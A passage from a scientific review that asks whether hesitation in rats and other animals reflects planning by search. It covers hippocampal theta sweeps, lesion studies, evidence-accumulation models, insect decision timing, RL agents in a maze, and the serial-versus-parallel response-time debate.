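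Yu and colleagues also found that, in the last five seconds of waiting, sweeps were better aligned with the goal before correct choices than before mistakes. They had to adjust for distance, because rats far from the goal made more mistakes even though their sweeps were more tightly aligned. After the adjustment, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or about 1% when they instead matched the two sets of choices for distance. With five rats, this evidence is only suggestive. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports a related result from a task in which the reward moved each day. Sequences in that task covered longer paths in each cycle as rats approached the correct stopping place. Neither result shows that good sweeps cause good choices, because a clear memory of the goal might produce both.

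In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026) dangled food from a fishing rod and moved it unpredictably while a rat chased it, so the rat could not have memorized where the food would be. Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain’s Searchlight*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that the sweeps narrowed from a wide alternating pattern into a beam aimed at the food. When the rat lost track of the food and found it again, the sweeps turned first and the head followed. If the food swung around behind the rat, the sweeps followed it there, sometimes while the rat sat still. It is therefore unlikely that the sweeps were only preparing the next movement.

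To test the sweeps when nothing outside the rat was attracting them, the researchers put a reward at the end of a tunnel too narrow for the rat to turn around in, so that it had to back out. Just before the rat began to reverse, the internal direction signal rotated by 180 degrees, towards the exit, while its head still faced the other way. Head-direction cells elsewhere in the brain, which act like a compass, had stayed aligned with the head during the chases. The sweeps therefore have a separate direction signal, which can follow either something the rat perceives or the direction it is about to move.

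The third study, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, comes from Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz's laboratory at Cornell University. Mesa describes rats that either foraged at random for water or learned three water locations, which changed from session to session. During random foraging, the sweeps alternated between left and right. Once the rats had learned the locations, this alternation continued, but some sweeps went towards the goals. These goal-directed sweeps predicted the path the rat then took and coincided with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

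The studies appear to disagree on this last point, because Yu and colleagues found no correlation between a sweep's direction and the rat's next movement. The difference is probably due to the mazes. A rat in an open space can go where its sweeps point, but a rat in the Honeycomb maze can step only onto the platforms the experimenters raise.

### A comparison or a pointer

Yu and colleagues describe goal-directed sweeps as a basis for planning. The sweeps are part of a search if the rat uses them to compare options, but not if they only represent an option it has already chosen.

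In the Honeycomb maze, the sweeps look more like a pointer to the goal. The rat doesn't know which two platforms will rise, so a sweep during the wait can't represent them as options. Once the platforms are up, a rat that knows the direction of the goal can choose the platform closer to that direction. If the goal is due north and the platforms lie 20 degrees and 80 degrees from north, it can choose the first by comparing the two angles, without predicting where either step would lead.

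Yu and colleagues' model supports this reading. It combines simulated direction cells and place cells with an extra input that indicates the direction of the goal. With that input, the model produces goal-directed sweeps much like the rats', and without it the sweeps alternate from side to side. The model doesn't select a goal, test routes or assign values, because the input already provides the goal's direction. Yu and colleagues suggest that this signal might come from the retrosplenial cortex, which encodes important locations, or from the prefrontal cortex. If there is a search, it could take place in one of those regions and finish before the sweep begins.

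A straight line to a goal can also be a poor plan, because a plan has to be a sequence of actions the animal could take, not just a direction. Nakano and colleagues point out that a rat running up the central arm of the M-maze has its goal behind it, because the side arms double back. A sweep straight at the food would point the wrong way. In the Honeycomb maze, the sweeps run towards the goal along lines that the rat often can't follow.

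A rat chasing the food on the fishing rod is an even clearer case, because it doesn't need to consider alternatives to know that it wants the food, and its sweeps follow the food wherever it goes. Vollan and colleagues call this an "attention-like mechanism". Edvard Moser, who worked on the study, told Mesa that he thinks it is attention, but that showing this would require evidence that the animal ignores other things at the same time. He also considers the sweeps a short-distance planning mechanism, but says that planning in general involves more.

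The study from Fernandez-Ruiz's laboratory gave rats three goals to choose from, so they had more options to compare. It would look like a search if sweeps reached several goals before the rat set off and the rat then went to the best one. But the published summary reports only that goal-directed sweeps predicted the coming path, which would also happen if the rat had already decided.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Comrie and colleagues, who found, according to Nakano and colleagues' summary, that theta activity represented alternative places, including distant ones, and changed with the task's rules and rewards during a session. A fixed left-right rhythm doesn't easily explain these results. But even these representations would amount to a comparison only if they were linked to a value for each place and to a choice that depends on those values.

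### Interfering with the pause

Only an intervention can show whether the activity recorded during a pause matters. Bett and colleagues destroyed an average of about 60% of the hippocampal cell layers in six rats and compared these rats with five that had sham operations. The rats had to find food in one of four boxes and return to that box on the next nine trials, after which the food moved.

The lesioned rats made more errors throughout. The sham-operated rats hesitated more before finding the food than after, while the lesioned rats hesitated at a similar, low level before and after. This fits the idea that the hippocampus contributes to hesitation when a rat has to work out where to go. But Bett and colleagues tested for the change in each group separately, and a significant change in the five sham-operated rats with a non-significant change in the six lesioned rats is weak evidence that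 the groups differ. Averaged over all trials, the two groups had about the same amount of VTE.

In a second task, the rats chose between a black curtain and a white one. The lesions affected neither learning nor VTE. A rat can therefore pause and turn its head from option to option without an intact hippocampus, so VTE alone does not show that hippocampal sweeps are comparing routes. However, the damage was incomplete, particularly in the lower part of the hippocampus, so the surviving tissue may have supported some of the learning and VTE.

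Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex, which communicates with the hippocampus, in rats performing the Restaurant Row task. The rats showed less VTE, and their hippocampal theta sequences became fewer and less orderly. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps start the sequences, but the disruption may simply have made the rats less engaged with the task, reducing both VTE and theta sequences.

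The nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus, connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Stout and colleagues (2022) suppressed it with a drug in rats that had to alternate between two arms of a maze. Theta activity in the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus became less synchronized during VTE, but the rats hesitated more. The extra hesitation came with repeated mistakes, as some rats kept returning to an arm that had just given them no reward. It may have reflected a failed comparison between the arms, or no comparison at all.

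Amemiya and Redish (2016) gave rats clonidine, a drug that reduces the release of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. The rats showed less VTE, and the hippocampal activity that remained favoured the arm they went on to choose. This intervention best fits a search, because a rat that considers only one option has less to compare and should decide faster. But clonidine is also a sedative and acts on much of the brain, so it could have made the rats commit earlier. The sweeps would then favour the chosen arm because the rats had already chosen it.

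Experiments that target the theta rhythm more directly give little evidence that a rat needs it at the fork. Nakano and colleagues describe two experiments that disturbed the medial septum, a region that helps to generate theta. In the first, disturbing it on the return journey harmed performance, but disturbing it on the way to the choice did not. In the second, stimulating it on the way to the choice had no effect, but stimulating it while rats waited between trials made them less accurate. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that theta matters more for storing memories than for using them. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (Joshi, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) also reports an effect on learning.

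These results are evidence against premise 2 for theta sweeps on the approach to a fork, at least in well-practised alternation tasks. They are weaker evidence about the pauses of a rat that doesn't yet know what to do, because a well-practised rat may not need to deliberate. A better test would detect sweeps towards one arm as they began and disrupt them, leave sweeps towards the other arm alone, and measure whether the rat's choices shifted.

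### How many sweeps fit into a second

If each sweep does represent one option, the theta rhythm limits how many options a rat can consider during a pause. The rhythm runs at 6 to 12 cycles a second, so a one-second pause allows 6 to 12 sweeps. A rat whose sweeps alternated between two arms could represent each arm three to six times.

Researchers often detect fewer sweeps than this. In their 2025 study, Vollan and colleagues found sweeps in 48% of theta cycles, which would give three to six a second, and in 73% when they recorded more than 1,000 cells, which would give four to nine. But those rats were running faster than 15 cm a second, so the figures may not apply to a rat standing still. The Honeycomb recordings, which include a lot of waiting, contained 137,651 sweeps over 118 trials that lasted 164 seconds on average. That is about seven sweeps a second, although Yu and colleagues defined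 a sweep differently.

Seven sweeps are enough to represent both arms of a fork several times over, but not enough to search a large maze. At one sweep per route, the 1,024 routes through ten two-way forks would take between 85 and 171 seconds. Even this is an underestimate, because sweeps are short. Hippocampal sweeps averaged 27 cm in the 2025 recordings, so a rat would need about four of them, end to end, to cover a one-metre arm. Covering two such arms once each would take eight sweeps, or between two-thirds of a second and one and a third seconds.

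The hippocampus may be able to represent a distant place without first representing the path to it. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) rewarded six rats for representing the far end of a maze arm while they stayed at the centre. The rats learned to do this, and in 65% to 75% of the rewarded events the represented position was at the target alone or jumped straight there. Only 1% to 4% of the events ran along the whole arm. If the representation can jump to the end of each arm, a rat could consider distant outcomes in far fewer cycles, so the number of sweeps is not a firm limit on the number of options it can consider.

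In a strict version of the serial account, a rat takes one theta cycle to represent each option, so every extra arm at a fork should add 83 to 167 milliseconds each time the rat goes through the options. VTE increased when Bett and colleagues added a third option to their curtain task. But it also increased in the lesioned rats, so hesitation can grow with the number of options even when much of the hippocampus is missing.

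## Slow choices without search: weighing evidence and gathering information

The brain recordings do not establish what a rat is doing while it hesitates. It could be searching, weighing unreliable evidence about its situation, or collecting more evidence. Weighing or collecting evidence would make the pause useful, so premise 2 would hold and hurrying the rat would harm its choices, even though the rat would not have to work out where any route leads.

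### Adding up noisy evidence

In a common laboratory task, a person or monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and judges whether they are drifting left or right overall. Many of the dots move at random, so any single glimpse is unreliable. A sensible viewer combines many glimpses and answers once the total evidence is convincing. This process is called *evidence accumulation*, and the standard mathematical model of it is the *drift-diffusion model*.

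In the model, a running total x starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

dx = m·dt + s·dW

The drift, m, is the average strength of the evidence, and the second term adds random noise of size s. The viewer answers "right" if the total reaches a threshold at +a, and "left" if it reaches −a. When the dots really are drifting right,

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am/s²)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am/s²))

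Tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. With the noise set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Drift (m) | Threshold (a) | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 88% |

Weaker evidence nearly doubles the latency, even though the viewer does no search. The last row shows a more cautious viewer, who waits for a larger total. With the same weak evidence, this viewer takes more than three times as long and makes fewer than half as many mistakes. A simple system that only adds up evidence can therefore also make good use of extra time, which is one of the three signs of planning that Guez and colleagues looked for.

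Each sample bears on both answers at once, because evidence for "right" is equally evidence against "left", so this is not the serial processing of premise 3, even though the samples arrive one after another. Premise 4 also fails, because the total represents which way the dots are moving, not what will happen after either answer. If the drift depends on how far the wait is from the rat's limit, the same accumulation of evidence would also make a rat slower to decide on near-threshold offers.

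Wang, Feng and Bornstein explain in *Mixing memory and desire* that the drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of a statistical test that adds up evidence until it favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rate needs fewer samples on average. We should therefore expect any well-adapted animal to take longer when the evidence is weak, even if it never plans.

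### Flies that take their time

Fruit flies behave as the model predicts. The University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014) describes an experiment in which DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour. They then presented that concentration from one end of a narrow chamber and a different concentration from the other. The flies chose quickly and almost always went to the correct end when the concentrations were very different, but took much longer and made more mistakes when they were similar.

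The title's "thinking before they act" is fair if thinking includes accumulating information. But the flies had already learned to avoid one concentration, so they only had to recognize it and produce a cached response.

Researchers have studied this delay in single cells. Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, recorded from a group of about 160 neurons, out of roughly 100,000 in the fly's brain, that influence how long the choice takes. Odour signals gradually raise the voltage of these cells until they fire, on about the same timescale as the fly's decision.

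Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene are slower at telling similar odours apart, and no more accurate. DasGupta compared this process to a bucket filling with water, and suggested that in the mutants either the water flows in more slowly or the bucket leaks. Recordings by Groschner and colleagues point to a leak. Signals reached the mutant cells at the normal rate and strength, but a potassium current that opposes the rise in voltage was nearly twice as dense, so the cells needed more input before they fired. These flies hesitate longer because they have too much of one ion channel, so their hesitation is not evidence that they deliberate more.

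### Ants that stop and look around

Flies resemble rats in the timing of their choices, and ants also make similar movements. A foraging desert ant sometimes stops, turns on the spot, holds still for 50 to 150 milliseconds and turns again, often reversing direction several times before it walks on. Researchers call this scanning. It is more common in unfamiliar surroundings and fades with practice, much as vicarious trial and error (VTE) does. *Minding the gap*, a study of nocturnal bull ants, reports that the ants scanned many times when the view along their route first changed and less often on later trips.

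If *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* is right, ants scan to compare options. The model trains a neural network on the views from a journey back to the nest. The simulated ant then turns through the directions around it and moves in the one that looks most familiar, without needing to know where it is on the route or which view should come next. This ant would satisfy the first three premises, because it pauses, the pause guides its choice, and it examines the directions one at a time. It fails premise 4 because it judges how familiar each view is but doesn't predict where that direction leads. An ant might in principle scan in its head instead of turning, but *Ant visual route navigation* argues that this would not fit its brain anatomy or behaviour.

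Some scans may not serve the current choice. *What view information is most important in the homeward navigation* reports that bull ants scanned more and travelled more slowly when experimenters blocked part of the panorama. The ants might have been trying to find their way or memorizing the altered view for future trips. If they were memorizing it, premise 2 would be false, although the ants would look just as uncertain.

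Freas and Wystrach (2026), in *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, explain the form of a scan without having the ant compare views. Their model uses two circuits that already steer a walking ant. One compares the ant's heading with its goal and turns the ant towards the goal, while the other alternates between left and right turns. Freas and Wystrach added a signal that halts forward movement at random. While the simulated ant stands still, its drive to turn builds up until it crosses a threshold and the ant rotates.

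High-speed video of real ants confirmed several of the model's predictions. Ants turned further when rotating towards their goal than away from it, and their stops tended to be longest just before they reversed direction. Other matches are weak. For instance, the length of a stop explains less than 4% of the variation in the size of the next turn.

The model also doesn't explain why the ant stops, because Freas and Wystrach impose the stops at random. They had some basis for this, since Deeti, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Scanning behaviour in ants*, had inferred from the number of turns per scan that scans start and end at random. But ants are more likely to stop in unfamiliar places, so some signal of unfamiliarity must affect the stops. Even so, an ant could stop, turn and turn back using just a familiarity signal and its ordinary steering circuits. The back-and-forth movement of VTE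 is therefore weak evidence that a rat is comparing anything.

### Evidence from memory

The moving dots and the odours keep supplying evidence while the animal waits, whereas a person choosing between two familiar snacks on a screen gets all the information at once. Yet people take longer when they like the two snacks about equally, and the drift-diffusion model also fits their choices and decision times. In *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, Shadlen and Shohamy (2016) propose that the samples of evidence in such choices come from memory.

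In Shadlen and Shohamy's account, a person choosing between two snacks might recall how one tasted last time, then how filling it was, then imagine eating it now. Each thought provides a value, which moves a running total towards one snack or the other. The brain might retrieve several memories at once, but Shadlen and Shohamy think it has to add them to the total one by one. Many brain regions hold relevant information, but the two suggest that only a narrow pathway leads to the neurons that keep the total, though they acknowledge that this anatomy is speculative. Adding memories one by one would explain why memory-based choices can take much longer than a single retrieval, which they estimate takes only about a tenth of a second.

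The idea that a brain retrieves its own memories one at a time when making a decision is based partly on an experiment by Kira and colleagues, in which monkeys watched a series of shapes before choosing a target. The monkeys had learned that each shape made one target more or less likely to be rewarded, and neurons in their parietal cortex tracked the running sum of this evidence. Nothing in a shape itself indicated which target it favored, so the monkeys had to rely on memory. However, the experimenters presented the shapes one after another, so the result does not show that a brain retrieves memories one at a time on its own.

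In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues tested whether memory contributes to ordinary food choices. They scanned the brains of 30 people who chose between pairs of foods and also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow. Longer decisions were associated with more activity in the hippocampus, and this relationship was stronger for the foods than for the dots. It remained when they controlled for how close the two foods were in value.

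They then gave similar tasks to six people with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue, and to 14 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients judged the colours about as quickly and accurately as the healthy people, but took almost twice as long to choose between foods. Their food choices also matched their own earlier ratings less well, so the extra time did not lead to better decisions.

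This result complicates the use of latency as a measure of deliberation. If the hippocampus supplies the samples, people with hippocampal damage should have less evidence to deliberate with, yet the patients took longer to choose. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients kept trying to produce evidence, failed, and fell back on a rougher sense of what they liked. This explanation is tentative because there were only six patients and their damage extended beyond the hippocampus. The slowing also does not confirm a specific prediction, since Bakkour and colleagues had said in advance that the damage might make choices either faster or slower. They also tested a simple rule in which people quickly take a food they love, quickly reject one they hate, and otherwise choose slowly and somewhat at random. The rule fitted the healthy people poorly but matched at least one feature of the patients'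 timing.

They also warn that the drift-diffusion model can fit the choices and response times of a person who never adds up evidence, but considers one aspect of the snacks after another until one decides the choice. The fit can be so good that this process is indistinguishable from accumulation, so a good fit is weak evidence that a person is accumulating evidence.

Experiments with reminders give more direct evidence that people use individual memories when they choose. In one that Wang and colleagues describe, people repeatedly chose between options, and each choice came with a picture of an everyday object. Occasionally, a memory question showed them one of the old pictures. Their next choice then shifted according to what they had chosen and won when they first saw that picture. Because the experimenters decided which memory to prompt, the memory must have influenced the choice and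 not just accompanied it.

### Where sampling becomes search

Whether a rat that consults its memories is searching depends on what it recalls. In Daw's maze, the two left-hand ends hold rewards of 5 and 0, and the two right-hand ends hold 0 and 1. Suppose the rat pauses at the first fork and recalls four earlier laps. Two began with a left turn and yielded 5 and 0, and two began with a right turn and yielded 0 and 1. The rat goes left because the left-turn laps averaged 2.5 and the right-turn laps averaged 0.5.

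If each memory records only how good the reward was, the rat is calculating a cached value from separate records when it has to choose, instead of keeping a running average. This is not search, and the rat will still go left, where it found cheese, after it has eaten its fill of cheese. If it remembers that the left arm had cheese, and judges cheese by its present appetite, then it is predicting what a left turn would bring now. When it does this for both arms and chooses accordingly, it has searched to a depth of one.

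To search deeper, the rat must link memories. Suppose an experimenter carries the rat straight to the second fork on the right, and beyond it the rat finds a new reward of 10. Back at the start, the averages are still 2.5 and 0.5, because the rat has never found the 10 on a lap from the first fork. It will turn right only if it combines two experiences, one of reaching the second fork by turning right and one of finding 10 beyond it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this chaining through successive places from repeatedly sampling the results of a single action. Chaining can produce a route the rat has never run from start to finish, which averaging past laps cannot do.

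Even a correct first turn would not prove that the rat did the linking during its pause. In an experiment by Wimmer and Shohamy, which Wang and colleagues also describe, people first learned which pictures went together, and then learned that one picture in a pair led to money. They later preferred its partner, although the partner had never paid anything. This preference was stronger when the hippocampus had reactivated the partner while people were learning about the reward. This suggests that the partner had gained its value before the choice, so people could retrieve that value instead of chaining the two associations when they chose. A rat could likewise connect the new reward to the first fork while it was eating, and then run to the right without stopping.

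### Pausing to find out

A rat may also pause because it doesn't know which situation it is in. In *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, Pezzulo and colleagues treat a hippocampal sweep as an action with a small cost. It reveals something about the maze, as walking into an arm would, but it draws on memory. Their simulated rat gives each possible sequence of actions a score:

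value = expected reward + expected gain in information

Some sequences go straight to an arm, and others begin with one or two sweeps. In the simplest maze, the food is on the left or the right, and a sweep retrieves the correct memory 85% of the time. A rat that thinks both sides are equally likely needs one bit of information to be certain. The memory gives that rat 0.39 bits, but it gives only 0.08 bits to a rat that is already 95% sure of one side. The benefit of a sweep falls almost fivefold while the penalty stays the same, so the rat stops hesitating as it learns.

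Further simulations show that uncertainty alone is not enough to cause a pause. In a maze with two forks in a row, the simulated rat could undo a wrong turn at the first but not at the second, and it hesitated almost exclusively at the second. This result came partly from the model's design, because Pezzulo and colleagues set it up so that a sweep at the first fork could not reveal the whole route. In another simulation, both arms held food, one twice as much as the other. The rat almost stopped hesitating even while it was still unsure which arm was better, because either arm held enough food that a sweep was not worth the time.

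Pezzulo and colleagues describe VTE as part of a search process, but in their model the search happens before the rat moves rather than during the pause. The simulated rat scores every available sequence on quick, habitual-looking laps as well as on hesitant ones, and hesitation is one possible result of the scoring. If real rats work this way, a pause indicates that a rat is unsure where the food is, but the absence of a pause doesn't show whether it has compared plans.

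Pezzulo and colleagues gave the simulated rat complete knowledge of how the maze works and chose the costs and rewards themselves, so the model does not show that real rats weigh information against reward in this way.

### Artificial agents that linger at a fork

A system can also linger at a fork without being designed to hesitate. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta et al., 2025) compared rats in a T-shaped maze with artificial agents in a simulated version. Depending on the rule, the reward either stayed in the same place in the room or was always in the same direction from the animal's starting point. An agent could see only the squares next to it, and at each step it could move forward, rotate left or rotate right.

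Each agent used a neural network that received the visible squares and estimated the future reward for each of the three actions. One was a recurrent network, which carried information from step to step, and it learned both rules. The other was a feedforward network, which had no memory of earlier steps and mostly learned to turn right, the correct choice in three of the four versions of the task. Both agents spent more time at the fork than at the start, and Pedamonti and colleagues relate this to VTE.

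Some of the extra time comes from the rules of the simulation. An agent needs one step to leave a square in a corridor but two to turn a corner, because it has to rotate before it can move forward. Researchers who measure hesitation by time spent at the fork will therefore overestimate it unless they subtract the step every agent needs to turn.

Any lingering beyond that still doesn't mean the feedforward agent is searching. It makes the same fixed calculation at every step and keeps nothing from the step before, so it could not consider the left arm on one step, the right arm on the next, and then compare them. Its extra steps are also rotations, which are actions rather than thinking steps. The recurrent agent is a harder case because it has a memory, and although its designers gave it no procedure for planning, training could in principle have produced a search inside it. Its lingering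 is not evidence of such a search, because the agent without a memory lingered too.

The recurrent agent shows how reward alone can teach a system to gather information. Pedamonti and colleagues made the cues near the start appear and disappear at random. Agents trained this way spent longer at the starting position, where they could see the cues, and afterwards coped better with missing cues. They had learned that waiting there led to more reward. A rat could learn to pause at a fork for the same reason, and the pause would then itself be a cached response. The agents' resemblance to rats showing VTE is therefore evidence that a pause in the right place does not require planning, but it doesn't establish how rats come to pause there.

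### Observations that would separate these accounts

Experimenters can hide the landmarks and smells beyond the fork, then see whether the rat still pauses and whether pausing still improves its choices. If the rat turns its head to collect information from outside, its choices should then be equally good on hesitant and hurried laps. If it is consulting its memory, the extra time should still help. This test would distinguish looking from remembering, but it wouldn't show whether a rat that remembers is also searching.

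Adding the same extra reward to both arms would test the account in which a rat pauses to reduce its uncertainty. The difference between the arms would stay the same, so a rat that pauses to find the better one would have as much reason to pause as before. In simulations by Pezzulo and colleagues, however, a large enough reward in both arms ended the hesitation. They suspect that real animals may treat the smaller of two rewards as a loss, in which case their model also predicts a pause, so only a sharp drop in hesitation would be informative.

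Experimenters could use reminders to identify rats that sample individual memories. Just before a rat reaches the fork, they might play a sound that it heard on one earlier lap. If the rat then favours the arm where it found a reward on that lap, even though its overall experience favours the other, it is probably using that memory. Neither simple accumulation of sensory evidence nor a search that uses everything the rat knows about the maze predicts this.

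The cheese test is the most direct test of search, provided that experimenters apply it lap by lap. They would feed the rat its fill of the food in one arm, then compare the laps on which it hesitated with those on which it ran straight through. A rat that works out the consequences during its pauses should avoid the unwanted food mainly on the hesitant laps. If it avoids that food equally on both kinds of lap, it has either searched without pausing or changed its preference beforehand. The experimenters would have to withhold the food during the test, because a rat that tasted it again could learn to avoid that arm without predicting anything.

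## Why rising response times do not prove one-at-a-time processing

A rat that passed the cheese test might still have considered both arms at once. The usual evidence for Premise 3, that the system considers candidates one at a time, is that response times rise with the number of candidates. Psychologists have examined this inference most closely in people who search short lists of digits or words, and have shown that a parallel process can produce exactly the same response times as a serial one.

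### Scanning a list of digits

Donders, in *The speed of mental processes* (1868), estimated how long a mental operation takes by finding the difference between average response times on two tasks that differ only by that operation. If someone takes 220 milliseconds to press a key when any light comes on, and 300 milliseconds when they must press it only for a red light, the estimate for recognizing red is 80 milliseconds. The subtraction works only if the extra operation does not overlap with the others or change how long they take. Because the method assumes that operations happen one at a time, its results cannot be evidence that they do.

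Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, varied how many times people had to perform the same operation. Eight students each memorized a list of one to six digits. Two seconds later they saw a test digit, and pulled one lever if it was on the list and another if it wasn't. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. With n digits on the list,

mean response time ≈ 397 + 38n milliseconds

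This straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the average times. In a second experiment, six students used the same list of one, two or four digits for 120 test trials in a row, and each extra digit again added 38 milliseconds.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at about 26 comparisons a second. The other 397 milliseconds of each response cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. People make these comparisons about four times as fast as they can silently name digits, so the process is probably not the silent rehearsal that the students reported.

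Sternberg also inferred from the response times that people scan the whole list even after finding a match. A person who stopped at the first match would make (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the digit was on the list, or 3.5 for a list of six, and n comparisons when it was not. Response times for "yes" answers should then rise about half as steeply with list length as those for "no" answers, but for lists of two or more digits the two slopes were nearly the same. Scanning the whole list can be efficient if checking for a match is slow and would interrupt the scan each time.

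Sternberg also considered whether the comparisons might run in parallel. If they all started and finished together, longer lists would take no extra time, but they did. If they started together but finished at different times, longer lists would take longer because people would have to wait for the slowest comparison. Sternberg therefore warned that a straight line is not conclusive evidence against parallel processing. But if the comparisons are independent of each other, there is a mathematical limit to how steeply the times can rise, and the students' times rose more steeply than that.

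Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how this experiment helped convince psychologists that a straight, rising line means serial processing. Few of them realized at the time that Sternberg had not ruled out a large class of parallel processes, those in which the items slow each other down.

### The same times from a parallel process

The simplest demonstration assumes that an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has run, so its duration has an *exponential distribution*. If each comparison finishes at a rate v, it takes 1/v on average, so a rate of 25 per second gives an average of 40 milliseconds.

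In the serial model, n comparisons follow one another. Each takes 1/v on average, so the total is n/v.

In a shared-capacity parallel model, all n comparisons start together and share the same total rate v. While k of them are unfinished, each runs at a rate of v/k. Any of the k could finish next, so completions arrive at a combined rate of k × v/k = v, and the average wait for the next one is 1/v. When a comparison finishes, its share is divided among the rest, so the combined rate stays at v and the next wait also averages 1/v. The average total time for all n comparisons is therefore again n/v.

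The two models predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same average, because in both the total is the sum of n independent waits with the same distribution. Any set of response times is therefore equally likely under either model (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1), so collecting more trials could never separate them.

In an independent parallel model, each comparison runs at the full rate v regardless of how many others are under way. Completions arrive at a rate of nv at first, then (n − 1)v, and so on down to v. The average total is

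(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/v

With an average of 40 milliseconds for a single item, the three models give:

| Items | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |
| 8 | 320 ms | 320 ms | 109 ms |

The independent model predicts slower responses for longer lists even though no item slows another, because the slowest of eight comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. The predicted times rise along a curve that flattens as the list grows. Sternberg compared the students' average times with a curve of roughly this shape and found that a mismatch as large as the one he saw would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. The shared-capacity model predicts a straight line, so this result does not count against it.

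The match does not require exponential times either. Suppose two comparisons each need 40 milliseconds of the system's full capacity. The system can finish one and then the other, or run both at once at half speed. Either way, both are done after 80 milliseconds. Any arrangement that keeps the full capacity busy until the work is done takes the same total time.

### Why a flat line is better evidence

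Townsend points out that a rising line is weaker evidence of serial processing than a flat line is of parallel processing. A rising line shows that capacity is limited, meaning that the system slows down when it has more to do. The cause could be serial processing, parallel processing with shared capacity, or a mixture of the two. A flat line can be strong evidence of parallel processing, because a serial system would have to speed up in proportion to its load to produce one. To finish eight items in the time it normally takes for one, it would have to cut each comparison from 40 milliseconds to 5.

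A flat line supports parallel processing only if the system processes all the items instead of ignoring most of them. Parallel processing can also produce rising response times, as the independent model shows. So when Bett and colleagues gave rats a third curtain to choose from, the extra hesitation they observed was not evidence that the rats considered the curtains one at a time.

Some researchers have defended the serial interpretation of rising response times as the simpler one. Townsend replies that it isn't always simpler. With practice, response times can become almost independent of the number of items, and it takes fewer assumptions to say that a parallel process gained capacity than that a serial process became parallel. Townsend also objects to calling a process serial by convention when the data can't settle the matter, because later researchers tend to treat the convention as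 a finding.

### Slowing two items separately

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. They list three other properties that researchers have to consider at the same time: capacity, the stopping rule (whether the system has to finish every item before it responds), and dependency (whether the processing of one item affects the processing of another).

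*Factorial tests* avoid some of the difficulty by keeping the number of items constant. The experimenter finds one way to slow the processing of item A and another way to slow item B, then measures response times under all four combinations. The *mean interaction contrast* (MIC) is

MIC = T(both slow) − T(only A slow) − T(only B slow) + T(both fast)

where T is the average response time. Suppose a person has to finish checking both items before responding. Each check takes 100 milliseconds, and dimming an item adds 50.

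| Process | Both fast | Only A slow | Only B slow | Both slow | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
| Parallel, independent | 100 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | 150 ms | −50 ms |
| Parallel, shared capacity | 200 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |

A serial process adds the two delays, so the contrast is zero. In the independent parallel process the delays overlap, so dimming the second item as well adds no further delay and the contrast is negative. The prediction changes if the person can respond as soon as either check is finished. Dimming one item then does not slow the independent process, because the check of the other item finishes first, but dimming both delays the response by 50 milliseconds, so the contrast is +50. Experimenters therefore need to know the stopping rule, and they often fix it by using trials on which a correct answer requires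 checking every item, such as reporting that a digit was not on the list.

The test assumes *selective influence*: each manipulation affects the processing of only one item. For example, dimming A must not draw attention away from B. The shared-capacity process in the table breaks this assumption in a less obvious way. If only B is dim, A finishes after 200 milliseconds and B then gets the full capacity, finishing at 250. If both are dim, A uses half the capacity for longer, and B doesn't finish until 300. Dimming A therefore delays B, and the contrast is zero, as it is for a serial process.

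A negative contrast is thus good evidence against serial processing, but a contrast of zero doesn't rule out a parallel process that passes freed capacity from one item to another. The test does detect limited-capacity parallel processes that don't pass capacity on. If each item ran at half speed even after the other finished, the four times would be 200, 300, 300 and 300 milliseconds, and the contrast would be −100.

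Averages discard a lot of information, and an experiment with too few trials can miss a real interaction. The *survivor interaction contrast* (SIC) uses the whole distribution of response times. Let S(t) be the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded by time t. Then

SIC(t) = S(both slow) − S(only A slow) − S(only B slow) + S(both fast)

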